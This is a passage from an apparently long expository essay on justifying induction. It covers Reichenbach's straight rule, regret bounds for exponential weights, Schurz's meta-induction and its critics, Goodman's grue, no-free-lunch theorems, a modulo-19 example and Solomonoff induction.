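He defended the *straight rule*, which takes the frequency observed so far as the estimate of the long-run frequency. If 800 of the first 1,000 people who ate a certain mushroom died, the estimate is that 80 percent of all who eat it will die. For events with a constant probability, the observed frequency is the maximum-likelihood estimate, so the straight rule is a case of choosing by fit.

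Reichenbach called a sequence of events uniform if the observed frequency has a limit. The limit is p if, for any margin, however small, the frequency stays within that margin of p from some point on. Briesen's *In Defence of Science* reconstructs the argument from there. If the frequency has a limit, the straight rule is certain to find it eventually, because the rule's estimate is the observed frequency, which by definition approaches the limit. If there is no limit, no method can find one. Therefore the straight rule succeeds if any method does.

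Many rules other than the straight rule also converge to the long-run frequency if there is one. For example, one rule subtracts 6/n from the frequency observed in n cases, and gives 0 if the result is negative. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, the straight rule estimates 0.7 and this rule estimates 0.1. After 10,000 tosses the estimates differ by 0.0006, and the difference shrinks toward zero as the tosses continue. Other corrections can produce any estimate from the same ten tosses and still converge. Reichenbach replied that the straight rule is simpler, and Briesen finds this sufficient, but simplicity is not evidence that an estimate made today is accurate.

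The argument also establishes nothing about the short run. A frequency could stay close to 0.8 for a million cases and then drift towards a limit of 0.1, and an observer cannot tell from any finite record that the drift is over. Someone who wants to avoid false beliefs could also decline to estimate anything. Briesen concedes that the argument can exclude this option only by appeal to practical need, because people have to make predictions to live.

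The most damaging objection is that prediction can succeed even when frequencies have no limit. Consider a sequence made of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The frequency of 1s keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, but anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict every term. A soothsayer who saw the future could also predict a sequence that has no limiting frequency. Reichenbach answered that the soothsayer's predictions would be correct with a high frequency, and that induction would discover this. But he never explained how a person should combine induction about events with induction about soothsayers. Learning theorists later studied a problem of this form for different reasons.

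### Following the method with the best record

Suppose a forecaster predicts a series of events, one per round, and can consult N methods before each prediction. A *method* is anything that issues a prediction in every round, such as a fixed hypothesis, a procedure that refits a line to the data after each new observation, or a person who guesses. After each round, the forecaster sees what happened and each method's loss. The events need not come from a probability distribution, and an opponent who has watched the forecaster may even choose them.

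In such a setting nobody can promise a low loss, since the events might be unpredictable. The aim is instead a low *regret*, the forecaster's total loss minus that of the method that was best in hindsight. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, so the forecaster eventually does about as well per round as the best method.

The obvious strategy is to copy, in each round, the method with the lowest total loss so far. Learning theorists call this "follow the leader", and it amounts to reapplying the best-fit rule every round. Hazan's textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) gives an example in which it fails about as badly as a strategy can. In each round, the forecaster picks a number x between −1 and 1. The loss is x/2 in the first round and then alternates between −x and x, with negative losses counting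 as gains.

| Round | Loss of choosing x | Sum of earlier losses | Best choice so far | Its loss this round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x/2 | none | say 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −x | x/2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | x | −x/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −x | x/2 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | x | −x/2 | 1 | 1 |

The sum of past losses is always x/2 or −x/2, so the choice with the best record is always at one end of the range, and that is the wrong end for the next round. After 100 rounds, the follower has lost 99, while someone who chose 0 every time has lost nothing. Choosing 1 every time would have gained half a unit, so the regret is 99.5.

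Hazan attributes the failure to instability. The total losses of −1 and 1 never differ by more than one unit, but the follower jumps from one end of the range to the other whenever the lead changes. The example is artificial, but real sources of data can behave similarly. In spam filtering, one of Hazan's illustrations, senders have an interest in defeating whatever the filter has learned.

### Weighting methods by their past success

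The repair is to spread one's trust over all the methods in proportion to their records, so that a small lead has a small effect. The standard procedure, known as Hedge or exponential weights, runs as follows:

1. Give each of the N methods a weight of 1.
2. Predict the weighted average of the methods' predictions.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply each method's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η is a positive number fixed beforehand.
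4. Go back to step 2 for the next round.

After any number of rounds, a method with a total loss of L has the weight exp(−ηL). The learning rate η determines how quickly the forecaster reacts. If η is very large, almost all the weight goes to the method with the lowest total loss, and the procedure turns into following the leader. If η is close to zero, the forecaster weights all the methods almost equally and hardly learns.

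In Hazan's example, let the two methods be "always −1" and "always 1", and let η be 0.1. Their total losses never differ by more than 1, so the weights stay nearly equal and the weighted average stays within 0.05 of 0. The forecaster loses about 0.05 a round, or about 5 over 100 rounds instead of 99.

The guarantee holds for every sequence of events, and its proof is short enough to give here, in the version of de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*. Assume that every loss lies between 0 and 1 and that there are T rounds. Let L* be the total loss of the best method, and H the sum over all rounds of the weighted average of the methods' losses. The total weight starts at N. In a round where the weighted average loss is h, it falls to at most exp(−ηh + η²/8) times its previous value, by an inequality due to Hoeffding. At the end, the total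 weight is at least the weight of the best method alone, which is exp(−ηL*). Therefore

exp(−ηL*) ≤ N × exp(−ηH + η²T/8)

and taking logarithms gives

H − L* ≤ ln(N)/η + ηT/8

The first term on the right is the cost of starting out without knowing which method is best, and it falls as η grows. The second is the cost of reacting too strongly to each round, and it rises with η. They are equal when η = √(8 ln(N)/T), and then the regret is at most √(T ln(N)/2). Dividing by T gives the average regret per round:

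average regret ≤ √( ln(N) / (2T) )

| Methods | T = 100 | T = 1,000 | T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.186 | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.263 | 0.083 | 0.026 |

With ten methods and 10,000 rounds, the forecaster loses at most about 0.011 more per round than the best method. This bound has nearly the same form as the margin for a family of N hypotheses under the same-source assumption. But it has no probability of failure, because nothing is random, and it holds whether or not the past resembles the future.

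The forecaster must be able to predict an average. The proof limits the average of the methods' losses, and the loss of the average prediction is no higher than that if the loss function is convex, as squared error and absolute error are. If every prediction has to be yes or no, no deterministic procedure can give the guarantee. Hazan imagines two methods, one that always answers "yes" and one that always answers "no", and an opponent who makes the forecaster wrong in every round, while one of the two methods is right in at least half of them. The forecaster can choose an answer at random, with probabilities given by the weights, but the guarantee then covers only the expected loss, and only if the events do not depend on the random draw.

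Sterkenburg's *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* derives a much stronger result for probability forecasts under the logarithmic loss. When η is 1, the weights are the probabilities that Bayes's rule gives to the methods, starting from equal probabilities. The weighted forecast then assigns the whole record the average of the probabilities that the N methods assign to it. This average is at least 1/N times the highest of those probabilities, so the total regret is never more than ln(N). With ten methods, that is about 2.3, however many rounds there are.

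All these results limit the forecaster's loss only relative to the losses of the methods consulted. If the best of ten methods loses 0.5 a round, the forecaster can expect to lose up to 0.511 a round. The results are therefore compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems.

### When following the leader is safe

Following the leader goes wrong only when the leader keeps changing. De Rooij and colleagues prove that if losses lie between 0 and 1, the follower's regret is at most the number of times a leader is overtaken. In Hazan's example, the leader is overtaken in every round. But if the rounds are independent draws from one source and a single method has the lowest expected loss, then by the law of large numbers that method's average loss will eventually fall below the others' and stay there. The leader then changes only finitely many times, and the follower's total regret stops growing.

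So the same-source assumption makes it safe to act on the best fit alone. Someone who is sure of a stable source may even do worse by spreading the weight. De Rooij and colleagues describe a case with two methods, one of which takes the lead at once and keeps it, though it is never far ahead. Always following the leader has a regret of at most 1 in this case, while AdaHedge, their refinement of exponential weights, keeps the weights too even and comes close to its worst case, a regret that grows with √T.

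A forecaster who does not know which situation applies can have most of both advantages. The FlipFlop procedure alternates between following the leader and AdaHedge by comparing how much regret each has built up. Its total regret is provably at most a constant multiple of the regret of following the leader, and also at most a constant multiple of AdaHedge's worst-case bound. This matters for the dispute with Hume because a forecaster can benefit from a stable source without first establishing that it is stable.

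### Schurz's argument from meta-induction

Gerhard Schurz, a philosopher in Düsseldorf, saw in these theorems a way to complete what Reichenbach had begun. He first set out the proposal in English in 2008, in *The Meta-inductivist's Winning Strategy in the Prediction Game*. It separates ordinary induction, which projects patterns in events, from *meta-induction*, which bases predictions on the records of competing methods. The argument has two premises that do not depend on experience and one that does:

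1. Whatever happens, meta-induction with suitable weights will predict almost as well as the best accessible method, with an average regret that shrinks to zero.
2. Since nobody can show that any method is reliable, it is reasonable to use one that has this guarantee.
3. Up to now, inductive methods have predicted better than their noninductive rivals.

The third premise implies that meta-induction currently gives most weight to inductive methods. Schurz concludes that it is reasonable to keep preferring them.

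The argument avoids Hume's circle because the guarantee is mathematical and the success of induction enters only as a fact about the past. It also answers the counter-inductivist, because a method gains weight by predicting well, not by recommending itself. The soothsayer is no longer an objection either, since one who kept succeeding would gain almost all the weight, and the meta-inductivist would then make the same predictions.

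The guarantee also covers the short run, which Reichenbach's did not. For a pool of m methods and a convex loss between 0 and 1, Schurz limits the average regret after n rounds to 1.77 × √(ln(m)/n). This limit is looser than the bound above (about 0.027 for ten methods and 10,000 rounds), but the forecaster does not need to know the number of rounds in advance. A rule that predicted arbitrarily for the first million rounds and sensibly afterwards would perform acceptably in the long run, but it could not satisfy this limit.

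Schurz's theorem covers only accessible methods, meaning those whose predictions the forecaster can learn and whose successes the forecaster can track. The forecaster need not understand how a method works, so a black box or an oracle qualifies. The theorem does not rule out that a method nobody can consult would do much better. This restriction seems fair, since a forecaster can hardly be blamed for not copying predictions that nobody could see.

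The number of methods must also be limited. As Hazan notes, if the choices were unlimited, an opponent could assign a high loss to everything the forecaster ever chose and a loss of zero to some untried option. Schurz has a theorem for a pool of methods that keeps growing, but more slowly than exponentially. Sterkenburg argued in a follow-up, also called *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction* (2018), that the justification needs a guarantee for growing pools, because people can always propose new methods.

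### Sterkenburg's objection: only for now

Sterkenburg accepts much of the argument but thinks it falls short of justifying induction. One difficulty is that a forecaster can give a method the highest weight without following it. Suppose the pool contains a scientific method and 100 rivals, and after 1,000 rounds the scientific method's average loss is 0.01 lower than each rival's. Schurz's formula gives it only about 6 percent of the total weight. If the rivals agree with each other, the weighted forecast will be close to theirs. With a lead of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the scientific method would have practically all the weight.

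The conclusion therefore requires the strong empirical premise that science has done so much better than its competitors that the weighted forecast is nearly the same as the scientific one. This is plausible when science is compared with horoscopes at predicting eclipses, but less so for share prices, where inductive methods have no comparable record.

Even with that premise, Sterkenburg argues, the argument only supports following the scientific prediction now. The meta-inductivist's guarantee holds only for a policy of reweighting the methods after every round. Someone who stopped reweighting and committed to science forever would lose it, because science might begin to fail and another method might overtake it. Ruling this out would require projecting science's past success into the future, which was Hume's problem. Sterkenburg still considers the limited result important, because a person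 deciding today between a scientific forecast and an astrologer's needs a reason that applies today.

### Whether the justification passes down to ordinary induction

The philosopher Leah Henderson denies even the limited conclusion. In *Crossing Levels* (2023), she agrees that meta-induction may be justified, but finds no good argument for transferring the justification to ordinary induction. The transfer seems to rely on the principle that if two methods give nearly the same prediction and using one is justified, then using the other is justified too. This principle is false. A coin toss may happen to agree with a careful scientific study, but that does not make it reasonable to toss the coin.

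The principle would be more plausible if the two methods agreed for a good reason, for example because one was a rough version of the other. Henderson argues that the dependence here runs the wrong way. Meta-induction does well when ordinary induction does because it copies successful methods, but any success of ordinary induction depends on how the world is arranged, not on its agreement with meta-induction.

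In *Henderson on Meta-Induction and the Problem of Induction*, Schurz (2023) agrees that this principle is too strong to be plausible, but replies that his argument needs only a much weaker condition on how close the two methods are. His 2024 paper argues that people have to act as if they had some degree of belief in each outcome, so if meta-induction recommends certain probabilities as the best available, it is rational to adopt them. On this account, the justified beliefs come directly from meta-induction, and the transfer that Henderson criticises is less important.

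That answer addresses the practical worry better than the philosophical one. If science has a large enough lead, someone who follows the weighted forecast will predict what science predicts, whether or not we call the scientific method itself justified. But this person's reason for the prediction is the methods' track records and the regret bound. Hume was asking about the scientist's reasoning, and a scientist who had never heard of the track records or the regret bound could not appeal to them.

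### Schurz's 2024 reply on general conclusions

The 2024 paper is mainly an answer to Sterkenburg. Schurz distinguishes two meanings of the phrase "for now": that the justification is relative to the present evidence, and that it extends only to the next event. He accepts the first, since the same is true of every scientific theory, but tries to extend the justification beyond the next event.

His proposal is to score methods on distant events as well as the next one. The events may lie in the past if nobody used them to design the methods, so researchers can test forecasts over intervals as long as those between ice ages. Statisticians call the weighted forecasts *exchangeable* if they are the same for near and distant events and depend only on how often each outcome has occurred, not on the order. A person with exchangeable probabilities who has seen an event in two cases out of three gives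 it the same probability in the next case as in the thousandth.

Schurz holds that a person is justified in such a general belief under three conditions. The weighted forecasts must have been approximately exchangeable in every competition so far. There must have been many competitions, over different sequences and intervals, so that nobody could have produced the result by design. And the pool must contain the straight rule and, for each outcome, a method that always gives that outcome a high probability. These constant methods are included to reveal changes in the source. If an event's probability is going to rise from 0.1 to 0.9 in fifty rounds, the straight rule will do well on near events and badly on distant ones, and the method that always gives the event a high probability will do the opposite.

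To show that the straight rule will win when the source is stable, Schurz calculates an example with an event of constant probability 0.7, a pool of 100 methods, and a rival whose forecast is off by 0.2 in 40 percent of the rounds. He finds that after 1,000 rounds the straight rule has at least 11,638 times the rival's weight. An algebra error makes this figure too high. The expected squared error of a forecast f for an event of probability p is p(1 − p) + (f − p)², so being off by 0.2 adds 0.04 to the expected error, but Schurz's formula adds 0.124. With the correction, the ratio is only about 18, and it takes more than 9,000 rounds to reach 11,638. The straight rule still wins eventually, but it needs much more evidence than the example suggests.

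That is a serious practical limit for distant events. A thousand years of records contain only twenty successive fifty-year intervals, so methods can seldom build a decisive lead on forecasts of that length. Schurz adds that meta-induction can support generalisations only over periods for which people can test forecasts. "All ravens are black" is usually meant to cover only such periods, since biologists know that a mutation could change the colour. "All salt dissolves in water" is meant to hold for all time, but the two kinds of claim have the same record of successful predictions. To justify a claim about all time, Schurz says, one must infer a law of nature as the best explanation of the record, and he leaves open whether that inference is sound.

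### Which method has the good record?

The empirical premise assumes that we can tell which methods are inductive. Bakshi (2025), in *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction*, points out that Schurz's 372-page book on the subject spends less than two pages on this part of the argument. Induction does well at predicting sunrises and poorly at predicting share prices. If we count a method as inductive only in the fields where it has succeeded, the premise becomes true by definition and can't support the argument.

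Schurz and Paul Thorn have suggested borrowing the philosopher John Norton's criterion that an inductive inference is good if facts about its particular subject support it. Bakshi answers that this criterion and the meta-inductive one can conflict. In Norton's example, Marie Curie inferred that radium chloride has the same crystalline form as barium chloride. Her inference was good by Norton's standard from the beginning, because a principle of crystallography supported it. But the meta-inductive standard gave no reason to prefer it to its rivals when she made it, because it did not yet have a better record than they did.

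Sterkenburg avoids the problem by treating science as a single method and comparing it with plainly unscientific ones. This is enough to choose between a meteorologist and a fortune-teller, but not between two scientific hypotheses that have made identical predictions so far, because equal records get equal weights. Bakshi notes that for any inductive method, others match its whole record but differ from it later, and a forecaster who looks only at past success has no reason to prefer one to another.

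## Why equally good fits can disagree about the future

Two hypotheses can fit every observation made so far and still make different predictions about the next one. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, because the data do not determine which hypothesis to accept. It can happen even when every observation is exact and every fit is perfect, so it does not depend on measurement errors like those that distorted the polynomial in the five-point example. Choosing between such hypotheses requires a reason other than fit.

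### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in 1955. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, such as the start of 2050, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, so they are all grue too. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the record equally well. Both give the observed colours a probability of 1, so the law of likelihood favours neither. But for an emerald first examined in 2051, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

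If the grue hypothesis is true, the emeralds that nobody will have examined by 2050 are already blue, so no emerald has to change colour then. Waiting until 2050 would settle whether this version of the hypothesis is true, but there is another version for 2060, and one for every later date.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a time, since that depends on the language one starts with. An object is *bleen* if it is examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a time to define "green", as "examined before t and grue, or not examined before t and bleen".

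Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, describe Goodman's puzzle as a companion to Hume's. Even if we knew that past patterns will continue, we would not know which ones. Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched than "grue", meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Entrenchment describes which predictions people accept, but it is a reason to expect them to come true only if past habits of prediction are a guide to future success.

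### Counting the hypotheses that fit

A short counting argument shows that rivals like grue always exist, in equal numbers for every possible prediction. Suppose a function assigns one of k possible outputs to each of n possible inputs, and someone observes the true outputs for m of the inputs without error. We then count the functions that fit these observations.

A function that fits has no freedom on the m observed inputs. On each of the other n − m inputs it can take any of k values, so the number of functions that fit is

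k × k × … × k = kⁿ⁻ᵐ

For any unobserved input x′ and any output y, there are kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions that fit the data and give y at x′, because their values can still vary on the other n − m − 1 unobserved inputs. This count is the same for every y, so exactly one in k of the functions that fit the data perfectly gives each possible output at x′.

Results of this kind are called *no-free-lunch theorems*. If every function is equally probable at the start, the functions that fit the observations remain equally probable afterward, and each output at x′ has probability 1/k. If someone then draws functions at random from those that fit and keeps the first one that also fits held-out data, its values outside the training and held-out data are still no better than random guesses.

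The computer scientist David Wolpert, who published several such theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the claim with a bowl of oatmeal that is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. Any rule that predicts each morning's verdict from the earlier ones makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two in another three, and three in the last. A rule that predicts today will be like yesterday therefore has the same totals as one that predicts the opposite.

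Critics of Wolpert's average object that it gives every history the same weight, which is itself an assumption about the world. Someone who accepts it learns nothing from past mornings, just as someone who considers every sequence of heads and tails equally probable learns nothing from past tosses. All methods do equally badly under Wolpert's average because it describes a world in which learning is impossible, and nobody has to accept that our world is like that.

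A weaker theorem still holds without any weighting. For every method that uses only the data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another method does well. So each method must have an *inductive bias*, which is whatever leads it to choose one hypothesis over another when the data alone do not determine the choice. The bias may be a choice of model family, a set of starting probabilities, or a tendency to connect points with smooth curves.

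### An example with 19 numbers

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The inputs and outputs are the integers modulo 19, the numbers from 0 to 18 with arithmetic that wraps around, so 15 + 6 is 2. An unknown function gives 4 at the input 4, 8 at 8 and 11 at 11, and the problem is to predict what it gives at 0.

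Most people would guess the identity, f₁(x) = x, and answer 0. But the following cubic also fits:

f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) = x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 (modulo 19)

The product (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is zero at the three observed inputs, so adding it to x leaves the fit perfect. At 0 the product is −352, which is 9 modulo 19, so f₂ predicts 9.

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
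| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| f₂ | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 11 |

Because 19 is a prime number, the product is zero only at the three observed inputs, so the two functions differ at the other 16. Adding the product twice, three times and so on gives more cubics that fit the data. Counting the identity, there are 19 such functions, and each gives a different one of the 19 possible outputs at 0.

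These are a tiny part of the total. By the counting argument, 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the three observations. About 15 quintillion of them give 0 at the input 0, and exactly as many give each of the other possible values, including 9.

### Why a small family does not settle it

Learning theory seems to offer a reason to prefer the identity. It belongs to the family of straight lines, a₁x + a₀, which has only 19² = 361 members. The family of all cubics has 19⁴ = 130,321 members and can match any three outputs at the inputs 4, 8 and 11, so finding a cubic that fits is no evidence of anything. Straight lines can match only one in 19 of the possible sets of three outputs, so finding a line that fits is mildly surprising and a mild reason to trust it.

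However, the cubic f₂ also belongs to a small family. Consider all functions of the form

x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ (modulo 19)

This family also has 361 members and can match only one in 19 of the possible sets of outputs. Its only member that fits the data is f₂. So belonging to a small family is no more a reason to trust the identity than to trust f₂.

Somebody designed this second family after seeing the data, which is a fair objection to the procedure because the guarantees of learning theory cover only families specified in advance. But the objection does not show which family to specify. Each choice of coefficients for x³ and x² gives a family of 361 functions, and there are 361 such families, one of which is the straight lines. Nineteen of these families contain a function that fits the three observations, and those 19 functions make 19 different predictions at 0. Specifying any one of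 the 361 families in advance would give exactly the same guarantee against overfitting as specifying the straight lines.

The guarantee does not help if the chosen family contains no good function. If the true function is the identity, no member of the family containing f₂ is right at more than three of the 19 inputs, and the same limit applies to straight lines if the true function is f₂. Preferring low-degree polynomials is not a safe rule either. The function that equals 0 for inputs up to 9 and equals 10 for larger inputs is easy to describe, but the best straight line is right at only ten of the 19 inputs.

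The capacity of a family of rules, as measured by VC dimension, does not favor one pattern over another. Suppose we have a family of yes-or-no rules and any additional rule g, however strange. We can make a new family by reversing every rule's answers on exactly the cases where g gives "yes". Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the new family has the same VC dimension as the old one, because any two patterns of labels that differed before the reversal still differ after it.

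### Learning the bias from past problems

People usually defend a preference for straight lines by experience, arguing that simple functions were right in earlier problems and so will probably be right in this one. This raises the same question again, now about the series of problems. Suppose each problem in the series, once solved, reveals a complete function on the integers modulo 19. There are 19¹⁹ such functions. If we number them, the series is itself a function that maps each problem's position to the number of its solution.

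The counting argument now applies again, with 19¹⁹ possible outputs instead of 19. Even if the first hundred problems all had the identity as their solution, equally many of the hypotheses that fit them predict each of the 19¹⁹ functions for problem 101. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that experience cannot be the ultimate source of an inductive bias, although it can sharpen one that a learner already has.

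Their toy model of evolution illustrates the same point. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function on the integers modulo 19. Each day brings one input, and only the creatures whose function returns that input unchanged survive. After days with the inputs 4, 8 and 11, the survivors all fit the record perfectly. If the original population contained every function in equal numbers, only one survivor in 19 will live through a fourth day with a new input, the same fraction as if there had been no selection. If functions that simple circuits can compute were more common from the start, as is plausible for real chemistry, the survivors will do much better because of that initial bias.

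### Justification relative to a family

The no-free-lunch theorems concern methods that take in only data. The best-fit rule also needs someone to supply a family of models before it can produce a result. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore require only that such methods be justified relative to the supplied family, and Sterkenburg claims that the best-fit rule has this justification.

They apply this to Wolpert's striking claim that cross-validation has no better justification than its reverse. Cross-validation fits several methods on part of the data, tests them on the rest, and picks the one that did best. The reverse procedure picks the one that did worst. For the simplest version, which fits on one half and tests on the other, they show that if there are N methods and m independent cases from one source, then

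expected error after choosing ≤ expected error of the best method + √( ln(N) / m )

With ten methods and 1,000 cases, the last term is 0.048. If the methods' expected errors range from 0.10 to 0.40, cross-validation has an expected error of at most 0.148. By the same reasoning, the reverse procedure comes close to the worst method, so its expected error is at least 0.352. With other expected errors, the reverse procedure can do slightly better than cross-validation, but never by more than 0.096 for these numbers of methods and cases. If all ten methods are useless, as they would be on average in Wolpert's random world, the two procedures are about equally bad.

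I think this is a convincing reply to the claim that all methods are equally good, because the bound holds for every possible source and so does not depend on how anyone weights them. The reply still requires the same-source assumption, and it compares only the methods on the list.

In the example with 19 numbers, the reply doesn't settle which number to predict. The best-fit rule justifies predicting 0 relative to the straight lines and 9 relative to the other family. Starting with many families and penalising the larger ones doesn't help, because, as Sterkenburg notes elsewhere, that procedure also needs a restrictive choice at the start and is justified only relative to that choice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept this, and say that a full defence of a prediction would also have to defend the family, and that this is Hume's original problem. They add that the separation of method from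 family is less clear in deep learning, where it is hard to say which family a network is really choosing from.

### Local facts in place of general rules

The philosopher Elliott Sober argued that every induction needs some assumption, but they don't all have to need the same one. Similarly, the fact that everybody has a mother doesn't mean that one person is everybody's mother. Sober thought Hume confused these two claims when he supposed that every induction relies on the uniformity of nature.

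John Norton's material theory of induction, from which Schurz and Thorn suggested borrowing a criterion, builds on a similar idea. In this theory, facts about each subject justify particular inferences, and there are no general rules of induction. The facts about crystals that supported Marie Curie's inference about the crystalline form of radium chloride would not have justified inferring that all samples of it weigh the same.

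The theory handles emeralds well. Emeralds are beryl crystals, and traces of chromium or vanadium make them green. Their chemistry doesn't depend on whether someone examines them before 2050. Gemmologists therefore have a reason to expect the next emerald to be green, and it has nothing to do with which word is shorter or more familiar. The theory also explains why the example with 19 numbers is so baffling. Nobody has said what the function represents, so no facts support any prediction at 0. If the numbers were readings from a dial that displays its input, the identity function would be the right guess.

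But chemists also learned about chromium from samples, all examined before 2050. A doubter can suppose that chromium makes beryl green in crystals examined before 2050 and blue in the others. Defending the chemistry requires further facts, which rest on further inductions, with no obvious end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald discuss whether this regress is any better than Hume's circle. The philosopher Samir Okasha finds it less troubling because each step relies on a specific assumption that people can examine, whereas the uniformity of nature is one enormous assumption that nobody can test. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not think this settles the matter, but they agree that it is much closer to how justification works in actual research.

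Marc Lange raises a separate objection. He has described cases in the history of science where people drew inductive conclusions with very little background theory. If those inferences were reasonable, something other than local facts must sometimes justify induction.

### Shorter programs, higher probability

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of complexity, proposed a universal answer in 1964. Represent all observations as a string of zeros and ones, and consider every computer program that prints a string beginning with those observations. *Solomonoff induction* gives each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length. The starting probability of a string x is

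P(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over the programs p whose output begins with x

where the sum leaves out any program that only adds unnecessary bits to a shorter one already counted. The result is roughly the probability of producing x by feeding coin tosses into a computer as its program. To predict the next symbol, compare the total for x followed by 0 with the total for x followed by 1.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a string of ten zeros. A program that prints zeros forever takes two lines of Python. A program that prints ten zeros and then only ones also fits the string, but it is longer because it has to count. Solomonoff prediction halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, so if the second program is 20 bits longer, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. The ten zeros don't change that ratio because both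 programs fit them equally well, so the prediction is another zero.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff's method solves the problem of formalising induction, partly because it has strong guarantees. If some program predicts the data well, the method's total logarithmic loss exceeds that program's by no more than about the program's length in bits, however long the data continue. This extends the bound for forecasters who weight methods by their past success to an infinite list of methods, where shorter ones start with more weight.

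But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Neth describes "gruesome" universal computers, for which printing ten zeros and then ones is a basic operation and printing only zeros takes a longer program. Such a machine can compute everything that an ordinary one can, but weighting programs by their length on it favours a one after ten zeros. This is Goodman's argument about "green" and "grue", with programming languages in place of English.

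Advocates reply with the invariance theorem. Any universal computer can run another's programs if it first reads an interpreter, a program that translates them. So the shortest program for a string on one machine is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest on another. In the long run, this difference is small per prediction. If the interpreter is 1,000 bits long, the difference over a million predictions is at most about 0.001 bits each. But a forecaster who gives every symbol a probability of 1/2 loses one bit per round, so 1,000 bits is enough to cover 1,000 rounds of pure guessing. The theorem therefore does not settle what to expect from the next emerald. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that for any particular sequence, a suitable choice of machines can make the ratio between the probabilities they assign to it arbitrarily large.

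Another drawback is that nobody can carry out the method. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a simple argument that no computable method can learn every computable pattern. Given any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by writing 0 at each step if the predictor gives 1 a probability of at least one half, and writing 1 otherwise. The predictor never gives the symbol that comes next a probability above one half, but another program can predict the sequence perfectly because it follows a fixed rule. Solomonoff's method escapes this argument only because no program can compute it.

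Defenders of Solomonoff's method recommend approximating it, for example by limiting how long each program may run. Neth shows that this defence conflicts with the reply about the long run. Two computable approximations can rule out different sequences entirely, and then no theorem ensures that they will ever agree. Their disagreement may even grow as evidence accumulates. Sterkenburg's more basic criticism is that the advice to approximate excludes nothing, because for any computable method one can choose a machine and a time limit that make that method an approximation to Solomonoff's.

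He also doubts that the preference for short programs explains the guarantees. They hold because every computable hypothesis receives some weight, and many other ways of assigning the weights would also ensure this. Any set of starting probabilities favours short descriptions in some language, since one can always design a code that gives the most probable strings the shortest names. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the choice of language is itself part of the inductive bias. It also mentions Chen's proposal to accept as a fundamental principle that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Accepting that principle provides an answer to the grue problem, but one still has to say which language to measure simplicity in.

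### What a forecaster can reach from here

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that simplicity means nothing in the abstract. They propose favouring predictions that are *accessible* from a forecaster's present information. For example, to produce the text of *Hamlet*, someone who has never seen the play needs the whole text, someone with an internet connection needs only a short command, and someone who has memorised it needs only the title. The shorter the instruction someone needs to produce something, given what they already have, the more accessible it is to them.

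To make this precise, put all of the forecaster's information into a store q that programs can consult. The store includes every programming language, data set and scientific theory available to the forecaster. Let M(x | q) be Solomonoff's probability for x when programs can read q. Now consider a rival predictor with code p that gives the data x the probability R(x). With the logarithmic loss in bits, the forecaster's regret is

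regret = log₂( R(x) / M(x | q) )

If the forecaster had the rival's code as well as q, a short fixed program could run the rival, so M(x | p, q) would be at least R(x) multiplied by a constant. Therefore

regret ≤ log₂( M(x | p, q) / M(x | q) ) + constant

The first term on the right measures how much the rival's code would help someone who already has q to predict x. A rival can therefore do much better only if its code already contains information about the data that the forecaster lacks, such as next year's sports results.

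A second theorem limits the chances of inventing such a rival. If a process starts from q, adds r bits of new code and uses any amount of randomness, the expected information about x in its output is at most r bits, plus a constant. The probability of exceeding this limit by ten bits or more is below one in a thousand. Looking for a better method without new information will therefore almost certainly bring small gains at most. As in Schurz's defence of meta-induction, the claim is that no available alternative is much better. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that the predictions may turn out badly.

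In the example with 19 numbers, accessibility separates the two functions for someone with ordinary mathematical knowledge. A forecaster can easily write a program that settles on the identity after the first observation, f(4) = 4. No accessible program would single out f₂ until all three observations had been made, because its construction uses the numbers 4, 8 and 11. The perfect fit of f₂ is therefore less impressive than that of the identity.

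Some limits of the theorem are technical. The ideal forecaster is incomputable, like Solomonoff's original. The theorem also holds only for the logarithmic loss, which lets a forecaster hedge by giving moderate probabilities. If each forecast must be 0 or 1, some sequence makes the ideal forecaster wrong every time, as the opponent does in Hazan's example.

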